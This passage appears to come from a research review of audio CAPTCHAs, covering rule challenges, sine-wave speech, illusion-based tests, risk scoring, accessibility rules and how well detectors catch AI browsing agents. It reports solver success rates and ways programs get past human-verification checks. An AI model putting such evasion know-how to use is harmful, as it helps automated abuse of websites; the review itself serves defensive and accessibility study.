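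The remaining possibility is that the rebuilt recordings sounded worse than the originals. Bao and colleagues say they followed the official designs, but they don't report which recognisers they fitted the sound to or how strongly they distorted it. They excluded Ding and colleagues' scheme partly because its official code wasn't public, which suggests they used official code where they could. The aaeCAPTCHA code is on i-hossen's GitHub page, so that scheme should have been the easiest to rebuild faithfully, yet its human success rate fell by 62 points.

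A difference in the strength of the distortion can't explain both the lower human success rate and the machines' improvement, because it should have made the challenges harder for both or easier for both. The machines most likely improved because the solvers had changed. Distortion fitted to DeepSpeech may affect a very different model little more than random noise of the same size would, and such models now cope well with noise.

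A mistake in rebuilding the recordings could have had the same effect, by leaving audible distortion that no longer misled any recogniser. Testing the rebuilt recordings on the original target recognisers would rule this out, but Bao and colleagues report no such test. The fall in human success is therefore less certain than the rise in machine success, at least for aaeCAPTCHA and Yeehaw Junction. Even at the original human success rates, a website using either scheme would now turn away at least a quarter of its human visitors and let a program through on almost half of its attempts.

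## The view that transcription is the wrong task

Yeehaw Junction, Volcano and aaeCAPTCHA all require the listener to write down what a voice says, which is the task speech recognisers are built to do. A designer who expects recognisers to keep improving might instead set a task whose answer isn't in the transcript. On this view, audio CAPTCHAs failed because transcription was the wrong task, and better noise would not have prevented the failure.

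### Counting, adding and sorting sounds

In *Blind and Human*, Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020) arrived at rule challenges by trying to solve two usability problems: screen readers talk over the recording, and listeners have to remember a long answer. One of the researchers is blind and had experienced these problems. In their solution, the listener remembers a single number and types it once.

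Three of their four designs were rule challenges. In Math, the user calculates a running total (for "8 plus 4 minus 2 subtract 1 add 9", the answer is 18). In Character, the user counts how many times one letter or digit occurs, and in Categories, how many times one kind of sound occurs. The fourth design, Pauses, kept the transcription task but left longer gaps between characters. The study also included an ordinary challenge of letters and digits in noise for comparison.

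Sixty-seven people with visual impairments took part, most from the United States and India, and all but one used a screen reader. About half came back for a second and third session in later weeks. The table covers all 2,247 usable attempts, and its last column shows how many recordings software recognised completely.

| Design | Human success rate | Average time | Fully recognised by software |
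|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 89% | 31.7 s | 2 of 9 |
| Character | 87% | 32.7 s | 1 of 9 |
| Pauses | 76% | 35.4 s | 6 of 9 |
| Categories | 70% | 31.1 s | None |
| Ordinary challenge | 43% | 53.6 s | 0 of 3 |

Math and Character came close to the 90% target with the people audio CAPTCHAs are meant for, which few designs have done. But much of the improvement did not depend on changing the task. Users still transcribe the audio in Pauses, which scored 33 points above the ordinary challenge, compared with 46 for Math. The 13-point difference between Pauses and Math was not statistically significant.

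The 43% success rate for the ordinary challenge may also be misleadingly low. It comes from only three recordings, one of which had a success rate of 17%. The new designs began with a second of silence to give people time to move to the answer box, but the ordinary challenge did not.

Having to follow a rule also leads to mistakes. Some participants typed out the whole sum instead of the total. One asked whether to enter three sixes as 3 or as 18. Two people didn't count a rooster as a bird because they associated it with their alarm clock. The success rate for Categories was only 56% in the first session, which is probably a better guide than 70% to how first-time visitors would do. Math had the highest success rate but was the least popular. Only 52% preferred it to the ordinary challenge, compared with 73% for Pauses, and one participant objected that sighted visitors don't have to do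 arithmetic to get into a website.

Reducing the memory load also weakens security. Six random letters and digits can form more than two billion answers, but a count over ten items has only 11 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 9% of the time and fails both the 1% and 5% standards. The Categories recordings seem to have had only about five sounds each, which would raise the success rate of guessing to 17%. For Math, Fanelle and colleagues estimate a success rate of about 1% for a random guess and 3% for always guessing the most common total.

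Their test of speech recognition is too small to rank the designs. A program with a true success rate of 50% would fail on all three ordinary recordings one time in eight, so the zero in the table doesn't show that that challenge is the safest. The test was also strict, because it counted a recording as broken only if Google's recogniser got every item right. A program could count correctly and still fail the test by mishearing a letter that the question wasn't about. For Categories, no suitable off-the-shelf software existed, so the researchers trained a classifier. It judged 29 of 48 sounds correctly, or 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

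Fanelle and colleagues recommended their designs only for low-risk uses such as comment forms. They also observed that once a program has the content of a recording, applying the rule is trivial. The rule therefore adds almost no protection to recordings of speech, which still have to rely on noise, as earlier audio CAPTCHAs did. Recordings of other sounds are protected only until someone builds a good general-purpose sound recognizer.

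Audio language models are such listeners. Ding and colleagues' best solvers passed most Character and Math challenges, and in a 2026 study, Bao and colleagues' best passed at least 45% of Categories challenges. People still find these tasks easy. In the same study, their success rates on the three types were between 84% and 96%, and they took a median of only 16 seconds on Math.

### Real words among nonsense

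Meutzner and Kolossa's group in Bochum tried asking users to report the real words and leave out the gibberish, a rule that a program could not apply so easily. An English speaker can tell the two apart without help. A recogniser had more trouble and might transcribe both, because, as Ruhr-Universität Bochum explains, they have very similar patterns of frequency over time.

The group also built a challenge that relied on hearing instead of language, with spoken numbers that overlapped in pairs and an added echo, but it is still a transcription task. The word challenge is a more interesting departure from transcription because better hearing alone would not solve it.

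It worked fairly well at first, when people succeeded 60% of the time and the program 14%, a ratio of more than four to one. Fanelle and colleagues give a somewhat lower ratio, between 2.8 and 3.9, for the versions the group published in 2015. A 14% machine success rate is still far too high for a site that allows repeated attempts, but few schemes of that period gave people such a large lead over programs.

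The lead has since disappeared. Language models are very good at knowing which strings of sounds are English words, and their main difficulty seems to have been working out what the task was. In Bao and colleagues' tests, explaining how the scheme works raised the best result from 27% to 56%, almost as much as a worked example did. The 50 human listeners passed 38% of the challenges, took a median of 42 seconds, and gave the scheme 1.5 out of 5 for satisfaction, the lowest score of the 11 schemes tested. Bao and colleagues' rebuilt version may have been harder to follow than the original, as with the adversarial schemes, but that wouldn't explain why programs did so much better on it.

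According to Fanelle and colleagues, the Bochum researchers expected every existing CAPTCHA to be broken eventually and advised designers to draw more on human thinking. Language understanding must have seemed a safe basis for such designs in 2015.

### Speech reduced to a few tones

Ding and colleagues went back to hearing, but with a sound that recognisers have hardly ever encountered. Speech carries much of its energy in a few bands of frequencies, which move up and down as the mouth changes shape. Sine-wave speech replaces each band with one pure tone that follows its movement, and discards everything else:

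*x̃*(*t*) = *A*₁(*t*) sin *φ*₁(*t*) + … + *A*ₖ(*t*) sin *φ*ₖ(*t*).

Each *A* is the changing loudness of one tone, each *φ* sets its changing pitch, and *k* is a small number. The result sounds like whistling. A listener who knows the sentence can hear the words in it, but the sound contains few of the features that a recogniser learned from ordinary speech.

In IllusionAudio, a scheme by Ding and colleagues, a synthetic voice reads a phrase of at most two seconds, and a program converts it to tones and then lowers its quality by a random amount. The visitor hears the clean phrase first and then picks the converted clip that matches it from a small set. A simple program that used only loudness solved every challenge in a version without the random loss of quality, but none when it was included.

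No audio language model or two-stage solver in the study passed any of the 30 challenges in any setting, while people passed all of them on the first attempt. A recording counted as solved only if every listener got it right. This rule understated people's success on other schemes, but it makes this result stronger because it means people gave at least 90 answers without an error, and more than half of the listeners were visually impaired. The researchers gave participants a short training session and watched them over video, but even so, people did as well on only one other scheme, Geetest's noiseless digits.

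The 100% depends on the clean phrase. When Ding and colleagues removed it, nobody succeeded within two attempts, and 96.67% of participants needed more than three. If the researchers again scored each recording by its slowest listener, individual people may have done somewhat better. Ding and colleagues say that people can understand sine-wave speech and machines can't, but most of their participants couldn't understand it without the clean phrase. With it, they could recognise a phrase they had just heard. IllusionAudio is therefore a matching test, and the solvers' failure to understand sine-wave speech is only indirect evidence of how well programs can do the matching.

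The 0% pass rate is also lower than random guessing should produce. If the visitor chooses one clip out of four, for example, guessing would pass 25% of the time and fail all 30 challenges only about once in 5,600 tries. The solvers failed all 30 in ten different settings, so they can't have been guessing at random. They may have given answers that matched none of the options, or consistently chosen a wrong one. Either way, a website couldn't count on keeping programs below the guessing rate, which the paper doesn't report.

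Ding and colleagues tested only off-the-shelf models, and they acknowledge that an attacker with examples of sine-wave speech might be able to train a specialised one. This is a large omission because training on a scheme's own recordings broke eBay's challenge in 2009, after a general recogniser had failed. Ding and colleagues suggest changing the conversion settings from time to time, combining the conversion with other illusions, or adding evidence from the visitor's behaviour. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested countermeasures on a task without speech in *Attacking and Defending Behind a Psychoacoustics-Based CAPTCHA*. A detector trained on the task scored 59%, and 0.4% after they added the countermeasures, while people scored more than 90%.

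### Accepting the answer people mistakenly give

All of these designs still need machines to be worse than people at something, but Bao and colleagues question whether a CAPTCHA needs that. People mishear in predictable ways, so for some recordings most people give the same wrong answer. A website could accept that answer and reject the correct one.

Call the physically true answer *T* and the answer most people give *H*. In an ordinary CAPTCHA the two are the same, and the designer hopes that programs can't find *T*. Bao and colleagues choose recordings where

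*H* ≠ *T*,

and accept only *H*. They call this reverse-capability verification.

The simplest example uses a very short gap. Cutting a two-millisecond silence into the middle of one second of noise produces two sounds, as measuring the waveform confirms. But the ear can't resolve a gap that short, so people hear one continuous noise. The test asks how many sounds there were and accepts the human answer, one, so a program that analyses the recording correctly and answers two will fail.

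An illusion is useful only if nearly everyone hears it. Bao and colleagues tried 13 kinds of sound on 20 listeners with headphones in quiet rooms and required at least 80% to respond as predicted. For the short gap, 90% did. Two well-documented effects failed, including one in which people are supposed to hear a faint tone briefly after a certain kind of noise stops. Only 15% heard it. The researchers dropped two more kinds of sound that didn't fit a common answer format.

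They built two tests from the other nine. HIPI plays four sounds, and the listener labels each as rising, falling, without a clear trend, or noise. All four labels must match. YINGCHEN plays a series of ten short items, and the listener types how many sounds there were. Effects like the short gap make the accepted count differ from the true count. A website can require both tests.

Seven audio language models attempted 100 challenges of each kind, using eight strategies. The simplest was to play the recording with no further text. Others added an explanation of the design or a worked example, or took the most common of several answers. Fifty human listeners each attempted one challenge of each kind.

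| Test | Human success rate | Highest machine success rate | Random guessing | Median time for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPI | 78% | 19% | 0.4% | 51 s |
| YINGCHEN | 90% | 17% | 14% | 29 s |
| Both together | 76% | 3% | 0.06% | 82 s |

The highest success rates that the same models and strategies achieved on the nine earlier schemes ranged from 45% to 100%. The newer scheme is much harder for machines, and people solve it more often than they solve most of the earlier ones. Few proposals have been tested against such a broad set of current models.

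The guessing column, which follows from the number of possible answers, changes the interpretation of the results for the two separate tests. YINGCHEN's answer is always a number from 2 to 8, so a random guess within that range passes one time in seven. The best of 50 combinations of model and strategy scored 17%. If all 50 had been guessing, the best would probably have scored slightly above 20%, so the models showed no sign of being able to do the task. But YINGCHEN by itself can't keep a guessing program's pass rate much below 14%.

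On HIPI, by contrast, guessing almost never works. Most models scored close to zero, but the best one passed 19% of the challenges after being shown a worked example. If its errors were independent, it labelled about 66% of the sounds the way people do.

Requiring both tests is the strongest option. The 3% rate was measured on 100 pairs of challenges, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%. If the measured rate is accurate, the combination would meet the 5% standard of Tam and colleagues but not the 1% standard. It is also slow. Allowing for failed attempts, a visitor would need around 107 seconds to get through, about as long as Google's audio challenge took in 2010.

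### Whether better machines make the test stronger

Progress in AI weakens ordinary CAPTCHAs, but Bao and colleagues argue that it may strengthen a reverse-capability test, because a better machine finds the true answer more often and so gets rejected more often. This claim about the general idea is bolder than the ones they make for these two tests.

A solver's answer can be the accepted one, the true one, or something else. The three probabilities add up to one, so

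*P*(accepted) = 1 − *P*(true) − *P*(other).

If a model improves by giving the true answer where it used to give some other wrong answer, *P*(true) rises, *P*(other) falls by the same amount, and the machine success rate stays the same. Progress strengthens the test only if true answers replace answers that the website would have accepted. Whether it does so therefore depends on which errors today's models make.

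Bao and colleagues examined the answers that their tests had rejected. In HIPI, they counted how many of the labels matched the physical truth. The share ranged from 0% to 44%, which they interpreted as a tendency to recover the true labels. But random guessing among four labels would match the truth 25% of the time. Only ten of the 49 combinations of model and strategy did better than that, and seven of those ten used qwen3.5-omni-flash.

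Comparing that model with the more capable qwen3.5-omni-plus gives evidence against the claim. The flash version matched the true labels in 29% to 44% of cases and passed at most 8% of HIPI challenges, while the plus version matched them in 12% to 18% and passed up to 19%. The more capable model's answers were closer to what people hear and further from the physical truth, though one pair of models can't settle the general question.

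For YINGCHEN, the true count is higher than the accepted one, so the researchers checked how many of the rejected answers were too high. When the models were given a worked example, all of one model's rejected answers were too high, as were more than 79% of those from each of three others. The researchers describe this as a pronounced tendency towards the physical count. But the answer in the worked example was 8, the largest that YINGCHEN ever uses, and a model that favoured that number would produce the same pattern even if it ignored the audio. When results with the worked example are excluded, more than half of the rejected answers were too high in only three of 42 combinations, all from qwen3.5-omni-plus. In most of the others, the models usually counted too few sounds or gave no valid number.

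Many of the rejected answers thus matched neither the human reference nor the physical truth. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as a second line of protection, because a website rejects those answers too. But ordinary CAPTCHAs have always had this kind of protection. The models failed largely because they didn't recognize the sounds well, and nobody can yet tell whether their answers will move toward the human reference or the physical truth when they do. The low machine success rates are therefore solid evidence about the seven models in the study but weak evidence for the claim about future ones.

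### Who hears the illusion

The idea also depends on people continuing to make the expected mistake. Bao and colleagues point out that the accepted answer is the most common one, and that some people will hear something different because their hearing is more acute, less acute or unusual. The website rejects these people even if they are right. YINGCHEN's spoken instructions ask for the number of segments separated by silence, so a listener who noticed the short gap and counted correctly would fail.

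The results suggest that such people exist and that trying again wouldn't help them much. In the first trial, listeners gave the expected label for HIPI's six kinds of sound 87.5% of the time on average. If mistakes were random, 59% of people would label four sounds as expected, but 78% did. If failing one test were unrelated to failing the other, about one of the 50 listeners would have failed both, but four did. The numbers are small, and a few careless or confused participants could have had the same effect. Still, a visitor whose ears work differently may fail every time, unlike one who fails a noisy recording by bad luck and has a fair chance with the next.

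Nobody has tested these illusions on the people who most need an audio CAPTCHA. The 50 listeners were native English speakers from an online recruitment service, and the researchers did not specifically recruit blind or visually impaired people. Only three listeners were 55 or older, although hearing changes with age. The researchers also required headphones and a quiet room when they selected the sounds, which a website can't do. Ding and colleagues likewise say that IllusionAudio's results could change with background noise, playback devices and differences in hearing.

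Bao and colleagues did not test solvers trained on their challenges. Their attackers could give a model instructions and a worked example but could not change the model itself. The researchers note that training on labelled examples could more directly teach a program which answer the website accepts for a given sound, and they leave that test to future work.

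## The view that no puzzle can carry the defence

People who run websites often say that a puzzle is only one check and that security has to come from the other checks around it, rather than blaming faults in the recording such as too much noise, the wrong noise or the wrong task. Ullrich, dean of research at the security training college SANS.edu, chose a CAPTCHA for his own site on this basis. He writes that attackers can often get past a CAPTCHA, but that with the right one, doing so takes more effort than the data are worth. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) also describes the original idea as economic, with a task that takes a person little effort and software a lot.

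A short calculation shows why a better puzzle can't do this alone. Let *a* be what an attacker spends to reach the puzzle once, *m* the cost of having a program answer it, and *w* the price of an answer from a paid human solver. If the program passes a share *q* of challenges and the paid solver a share *h*, the cheapest pass costs

min[(*a* + *m*)/*q*, (*a* + *w*)/*h*].

A better puzzle lowers *q* and makes the program more expensive to use. But an attacker can instead hire people at a cost that doesn't depend on *q*, which limits how expensive the designer can make an attack. The designer can raise that limit only by lowering *h*, which also turns away real visitors. W3C points out that paid workers readily defeat even logic puzzles, and Chellapilla and colleagues calculated in 2005 that a spammer could hire people and still make a profit.

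The remaining term, *a*, depends on the website's other defences. W3C describes one way to raise it, called proof of work, in which a suspicious visitor's computer must finish a long calculation before continuing. This might cost the operator of a large bot network more than human solvers would, and it doesn't require visitors to see or hear anything. A website can also make each pass less valuable to an attacker, for instance by limiting how much a new account can do.

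### Scoring the visitor

Risk analysis is the most common of these surrounding checks. The service combines signals about a visitor's behaviour, browser and history to estimate how likely the visitor is to be a program.

Google doesn't publish its method, but the general principle is that signals that prove little separately can decide the outcome together. Suppose one visitor in ten is a program, so the odds that a given visitor is a program are 1 to 9. If programs are five times as likely as people to navigate without a mouse, the odds for a visitor who does so rise to 5 to 9. If programs are also four times as likely to arrive with no browsing history, the odds for a visitor with both traits are 20 to 9, or a 69% chance of being a program. These numbers are invented, and the multiplication assumes that the two traits are unrelated.

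In 2017, reCAPTCHA used its estimate to choose the challenge. According to Bock and colleagues, visitors rated as trustworthy only had to tick a box, those rated as doubtful got an easy image or a short string of spoken digits, and those rated as suspicious got ten digits or several puzzles in a row. Visitors with no history of using Google's services started at the hardest level. Website owners could also choose among three security settings, but Bock and colleagues found no difference in puzzle difficulty between them, which suggests that the stricter settings only added checks around the same puzzle.

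The third version of reCAPTCHA, released in 2018, dropped the puzzle. According to The Hacker News, it gives the website a score from 0 to 1 based on the visitor's behaviour, and the website decides how to respond. W3C reports that for unclear scores, Google suggests asking for a second form of identification, sending a post to a moderator, or combining the score with the website's own information.

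Outsiders can't easily judge how well such scoring works. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, note that the service processes some of the signals, such as the reputation of an internet address, on its own computers, where researchers can't observe them. A laboratory test of recordings therefore leaves out part of what a program would face on a real website.

### Limits on audio requests

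Services can also restrict how many recordings a visitor gets. Bock and colleagues encountered no such limit in 2017 and noted that a program could keep requesting new recordings until it got one it could transcribe with high confidence. By July 2017, Google had tightened the checks on the audio challenge specifically.

Tschacher passed reCAPTCHA's audio challenge with Google's own speech recogniser in 2021, but he didn't think the method would be easy to use on a large scale. Vumetric's *Researcher Breaks reCAPTCHA With Google’s Speech-to-Text API* (2021) lists his three reasons: Google limits how often a visitor can request audio, it probably tracks signs of automation, and it identifies individual devices by their browser characteristics. His success rate, which he first gave as 97% and later corrected to 91%, is therefore a poor guide to how many accounts an attacker could open in a day.

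The type of limit matters a good deal. Suppose a service blocks an address after its first wrong answer. A solver with success rate *q* then gets

*q*/(1 − *q*)

passes per address on average. That is about 0.1 at a 10% success rate, 1 at 50%, 9 at 90% and 32 at 97%. A rule that makes a weak solver nearly useless is a minor nuisance to a good one. It may even do more harm to people. On Google's recordings in Ding and colleagues' trial, the best solver passed 97% of challenges and individual listeners at most 74%, so the rule would usually block a person sooner than the program.

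A cap on the total number of requests doesn't have this weakness, since ten recordings can't produce more than ten passes. But everyone in an office or library may share one internet address, and a cap would count all their requests together. W3C reports that Google's service sometimes won't play any audio and displays a message that begins "Your computer or network may be sending automated queries". A blind visitor who gets this message can't go back to the pictures, as a sighted visitor could, and so can't use the website.

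### The easiest way in

Bock and colleagues pointed out that passing the audio challenge was enough to pass reCAPTCHA as a whole. Where visitors can choose between an image and a recording, an attacker will choose whichever a program solves more often, so the machine success rate for the whole system is

*M* = max(*q*_image, *q*_audio).

If programs pass 5% of the images and 90% of the recordings, *M* is 90%. A new image puzzle that cuts the 5% to 1% would annoy sighted visitors without lowering *M*.

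The same problem can return in systems that have no puzzle by default. Tschacher complained that the third version of reCAPTCHA still used the second, with its audio option, as a fallback. W3C gives a slightly different account, in which Google dropped the traditional puzzle from the third version but websites can add any fallback they like for visitors with unclear scores. In either case, a program that fails the behaviour check may get a second chance with an audio puzzle, which it is good at solving.

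Withholding the audio from suspicious visitors narrows this gap. If the service in the example refused audio to 80% of programs, their average success rate would fall from 90% to 22% (0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%). But blind visitors who are refused audio cannot pass at all, so the measure can be no fairer than the score that flags visitors as suspicious.

### Why services can't simply drop the audio

Removing the recordings would solve the problem for the website but shut out the people who need them. It would also breach W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which require an alternative CAPTCHA that uses a different sense. W3C explains that without one, some disabled people can't open an account, leave a comment or buy anything. The New Zealand Government's guidance repeats this requirement and advises avoiding CAPTCHAs where possible.

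An audio version meets this requirement but still excludes some users. People who are both deaf and blind cannot use the pictures or the sound, and W3C found that recordings in languages other than English were very rare.

W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* concludes that CAPTCHAs are hard for disabled people to use and increasingly insecure, and that no single replacement is ideal. It advises websites to measure the threat first and use the mildest defence that works. That might be a honeypot, which is a form field hidden from people so that only programs fill it in. A website that needs a puzzle should show it rarely and offer several kinds. W3C prefers checks that require no action from the visitor, but warns that these may collect personal data. The current text is a draft from December 2021, which W3C's members have not formally endorsed. It updates a full version from 2019, and according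 to W3C's *Updated Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA Note Published*, the first edition dates from 2005.

WCAG 2.2 adds a stricter rule for logging in. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains that no step of a login may depend on a "cognitive function test", a task that requires someone to remember, manipulate or transcribe information, unless the website offers another method or help with the task. Recognising objects in pictures, video or audio is exempt. An ordinary audio CAPTCHA can't serve as the other method because it requires the user to transcribe a recording.

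Many of the newer audio designs would presumably fail as well. Adding up spoken numbers is a calculation, and counting bird calls goes beyond recognition, much like W3C's example of multiplying the number of cats in a picture by the number of dogs. A challenge that only required identifying which of several sounds was a dog would probably qualify, but not under the optional higher standard, which has no exemption for objects according to W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) (Level AAA)*.

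The rule also applies to puzzles that appear only sometimes, such as after several wrong passwords, so websites that use risk analysis to decide when to show a puzzle must still follow it. Acceptable methods include a password manager that fills in the form, a fingerprint or a hardware key. These work because the person has already registered with the website. The rule doesn't cover opening a new account, when the website has no record of the visitor and a CAPTCHA is most useful.

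The two requirements leave an odd gap. A picture grid in which visitors select the cars falls under the exemption for objects, so a website could apparently satisfy the login rule while still requiring blind users to transcribe a recording.

### What providers offer

Google and Amazon still offer blind visitors an audio puzzle to transcribe. W3C noticed that reCAPTCHA's phrase version accepted misspelled and incomplete answers. This leniency helps both people and speech recognisers when they miss a word.

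hCaptcha (2026) puts more weight on not showing a puzzle. It reports that most visitors its paid services evaluate see none, and that puzzles remain useful because they raise an attacker's costs and slow attacks down. A blind visitor with a good score benefits from this as much as anyone. The figure doesn't reveal how often blind visitors get a good score, or what happens to those who don't.

Other companies are trying to reduce the number of checks. With Privacy Pass, a visitor who passes one CAPTCHA receives digital tokens and uses them on later websites instead of solving more puzzles. The cryptography prevents the websites from linking a token to the person who received it. A blind visitor therefore has far fewer recordings to listen to. But if the first check is an audio puzzle that a program can solve, the program gets tokens too. Cloudflare has also proposed that visitors prove they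 have a security device from a known manufacturer, instead of passing a test of hearing or sight. TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (June 2026) reported that Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify were developing a protocol for handling bots without CAPTCHAs, which they planned to submit as a standard.

### When the score is wrong

Risk analysis can reject the same people who struggle with the puzzles. Many screen-reader users navigate by keyboard, and W3C reports that doing so in reCAPTCHA's second version could bring up a traditional puzzle where a mouse user would only have ticked a box. Blocking cookies or using a private browsing window could do the same. A blind visitor who uses a keyboard and clears cookies would have both suspicious traits from the invented example above, for innocent reasons. The 2017 system might then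 have given that visitor the hardest recording.

Ullrich received only a few complaints about false alarms after installing Cloudflare's Turnstile, which usually runs without a puzzle. This is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because people who can't get into a website may also be unable to complain through it.

The scoring also needs data. According to W3C, the data used by reCAPTCHA's tick box includes six months of Google's cookies, the browser's language and plug-ins, and every click on the page. Disabled people have a further reason to object, because how they operate a page may reveal a disability they would rather keep private. Ullrich thought Turnstile seemed to have fewer privacy problems than reCAPTCHA, so the amount of data varies between services. But when a visitor shares less data, the service has less evidence to tell them apart from a program.

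Paid human solvers defeat every puzzle, which supports putting the defence elsewhere. But a service that looks for signs of a program may find fewer of them when a person supplies the answer, so it also needs limits on accounts and requests that apply whether a person or a program solved the puzzle.

### How well detection works

If security depends on the surrounding checks, those checks must detect modern programs. The hardest case is an AI browsing agent, which uses a language model to operate an ordinary web browser for its user. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five systems that work without a visible puzzle: reCAPTCHA's third version, hCaptcha, FingerprintJS Pro, Turnstile and Roundtable's own Proof of Human. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%.

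Roundtable sells one of the five products, chose the agents and ran the test, and it admits that others can't easily verify the results. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence about which product is best. The test is more useful as evidence about the whole group, since even the product with the highest detection rate missed 13% of the automated visits.

A second vendor's test produced a much wider spread. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports that Resemble AI's own product, RAD-S1, flagged at least 98.8% of the agents that six other tools mostly missed. Resemble AI gave neither the sample size nor the share of people its product flagged by mistake. The 98.8% means little without that share, because a system that flagged every visitor would score 100%. If one visitor in ten were an agent and RAD-S1 wrongly flagged just 5% of people, nearly a third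 of the visitors it flagged would be human.

The academic evidence supports the same conclusion but is limited. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared Cloudflare's bot detection with a new method based on how agents behave on a page. Cloudflare detected one of seven agents, and the new method detected all seven. A system that catches half of all agents would do as badly as Cloudflare's on a sample of seven about 6% of the time. If the researchers developed the new method on the same agents, its perfect score doesn't show how well it would detect others.

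So the surrounding checks have the same weakness as the puzzles, because they work only until programs resemble people more closely. One practical advantage is that a service can change a scoring rule without asking every visitor to learn a new task. Puzzles can still be useful as one layer among several. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a powerful Claude model that took so long over a simple image puzzle that the puzzle expired.

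Many websites don't have the other layers. The security company DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). The share with no defence against automated sign-ups could be lower, because DataDome sells bot protection and a website may let a program read its pages but stop it from opening an account. But if a website protects its sign-up form with only an audio CAPTCHA, an attacker's success rate there is the same as the solver's.

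## Why audio has been weaker than images, and whether it still is

The audio challenges in Google's reCAPTCHA used to be easier for programs to solve than the image challenges. In 2016 an attack solved about 71% of the image challenges, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb's *Robot Visions* (2026), and a year later unCaptcha passed 85% of the audio challenges.

Sano and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in 2015, when they used the same method on the audio and image versions of reCAPTCHA and succeeded almost twice as often on audio. However, reCAPTCHA accepted audio answers with one wrong digit. If this leniency tripled the success rate, as it had on the 2013 recordings, the program got only about a fifth of the recordings completely right, compared with nearly a third of the images. Part of audio's weakness may therefore have come from the leniency that human listeners needed.

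*Dazed & Confused* (2023) notes that by 2010 researchers had also beaten the main image-recognition CAPTCHAs of the day, with a success rate of 100%.

### Possible reasons for the difference

Bursztein and colleagues suggested in 2011 that people have a smaller advantage over computers in hearing than in sight, because far more of the human brain handles vision than sound and software for processing sound was already fairly advanced. This is a conjecture, because they didn't measure either advantage. The size of a brain region is also weak evidence of how far people are ahead of a program, and judging by Lippmann's 1997 comparison, people's lead in hearing was not small. The best support for the idea is that people did much better on visual CAPTCHAs than on audio ones in the large 2010 study, but the audio scores were low partly for reasons unrelated to hearing.

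Image CAPTCHAs also had small vocabularies, so the small number of sounds in early audio CAPTCHAs probably doesn't explain why audio was weaker. An audio solver had to tell only ten digits apart, which clearly made it easy to build, but Hossen and Hei (2021), in *A Low-Cost Attack against the hCaptcha System*, found only nine kinds of object in 5,000 hCaptcha challenges. Sivakorn and Gottlieb found 13 in 1,000 reCAPTCHA challenges, and five of those (bicycles, buses, crosswalks, motorcycles and cars) made up more than three quarters of the total. Audio CAPTCHAs also remained solvable after Google switched from digits to phrases, which gave them a larger vocabulary. Audio was even harder to guess at random, since a ten-digit recording has ten billion possible answers and a grid of nine photographs has 2^9, or 512, possible selections.

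Speech is also easy to cut into pieces, and there is good evidence for this because Decaptcha and the other early solvers depended on it. Results from images suggest that separate pieces help a program there too. One kind of reCAPTCHA challenge shows nine separate photographs, and another divides a single photograph into sixteen squares. Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave 200 of each to Claude Sonnet 5, a general model that can read images. It got 95.5% of the nine-photograph challenges exactly right, but only 50.5% of the sixteen-square ones. The larger number of squares explains little of the drop, because at the accuracy per square implied by the first result, the model would have solved about 92% of the sixteen-square challenges. Most of its mistakes were at the edges of an object, such as a motorcycle, where it had to decide whether a square contained enough of the object to count.

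But the ease of cutting up a recording can't fully explain why audio has been weaker. A grid of nine photographs is already divided, which makes it even easier for a program to handle than a recording with pauses. Solvers also got past overlapping digits, and current speech recognisers don't need to cut the recording at all.

The speech recognition industry explains the later failures of audio CAPTCHAs more convincingly than the early ones. In 2009 Sphinx failed on nearly all of eBay's audio challenges, so ready-made software had little to do with the early attacks. By 2021 a commercial service could pass nearly all of reCAPTCHA's.

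Image recognition also became a commercial product, and the 2016 attack on reCAPTCHA already used existing image-labelling services. But a transcript fully answers most audio challenges, whereas a visual puzzle may ask the visitor to pick, rotate or drag something. Teoh, Lin and colleagues point out in *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (USENIX Security 2025) that a provider can switch to a new visual task with very little effort, and that this defeats a solver trained on the old one. Audio providers have mostly kept the same task, although rule challenges show that they could have varied it.

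The best-supported reason is that designers had less room to make audio challenges harder. *Dazed & Confused* studied more than 3,600 people who met reCAPTCHA while managing real accounts at a university. They passed 93% of the image challenges and took about ten seconds on average. In Ding and colleagues' trial, individual listeners passed at most 74% of Google's audio challenges. The university's users were mostly students aged 18 to 25, and an earlier study found lower pass rates for images, from 71% to 81%, but even those are close to or above the listeners' upper limit of 74%. Designers can make a test with a 93% pass rate a little harder and still keep it usable, but a test with a 74% pass rate already fails too many people.

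Audio CAPTCHAs may also have been weaker because researchers studied them less. Bursztein and colleagues noted that audio CAPTCHAs had received much less scientific attention than image ones, even though websites offered them widely. Nobody has shown that more research would have produced a better audio test, but a lack of research is a simpler explanation than one based on the brain.

### Attacks on image challenges since 2021

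Image challenges have since become much easier for programs. Hossen and Hei's solver passed 259 of 270 live hCaptcha challenges (95.93%). They trained a small neural network on 45,000 photographs from a public collection, so they didn't have to label any of hCaptcha's own images. The solver ran on an ordinary processor with two gigabytes of memory and took about 19 seconds per challenge.

Their network labelled just over 88% of single test images correctly. At that rate, it would label nine images without a mistake only 32% of the time if its errors were independent. The actual success rate was three times as high, partly because hCaptcha often accepted one or two wrong selections. If hCaptcha always allowed two, the same calculation would give 92%. Many labelling errors also do no harm, such as mistaking a truck for a bus when the task is to select boats.

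*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024), from ETH Zurich, reports solving 100% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges, meaning that every run eventually ended in a pass. The researchers adapted YOLOv8, an existing image recogniser, using about 14,000 labelled images. Each run took an average of 2.71 challenges in the most favourable setting, and the program skipped some kinds of object that it couldn't handle. It labelled single images correctly 82.4% of the time.

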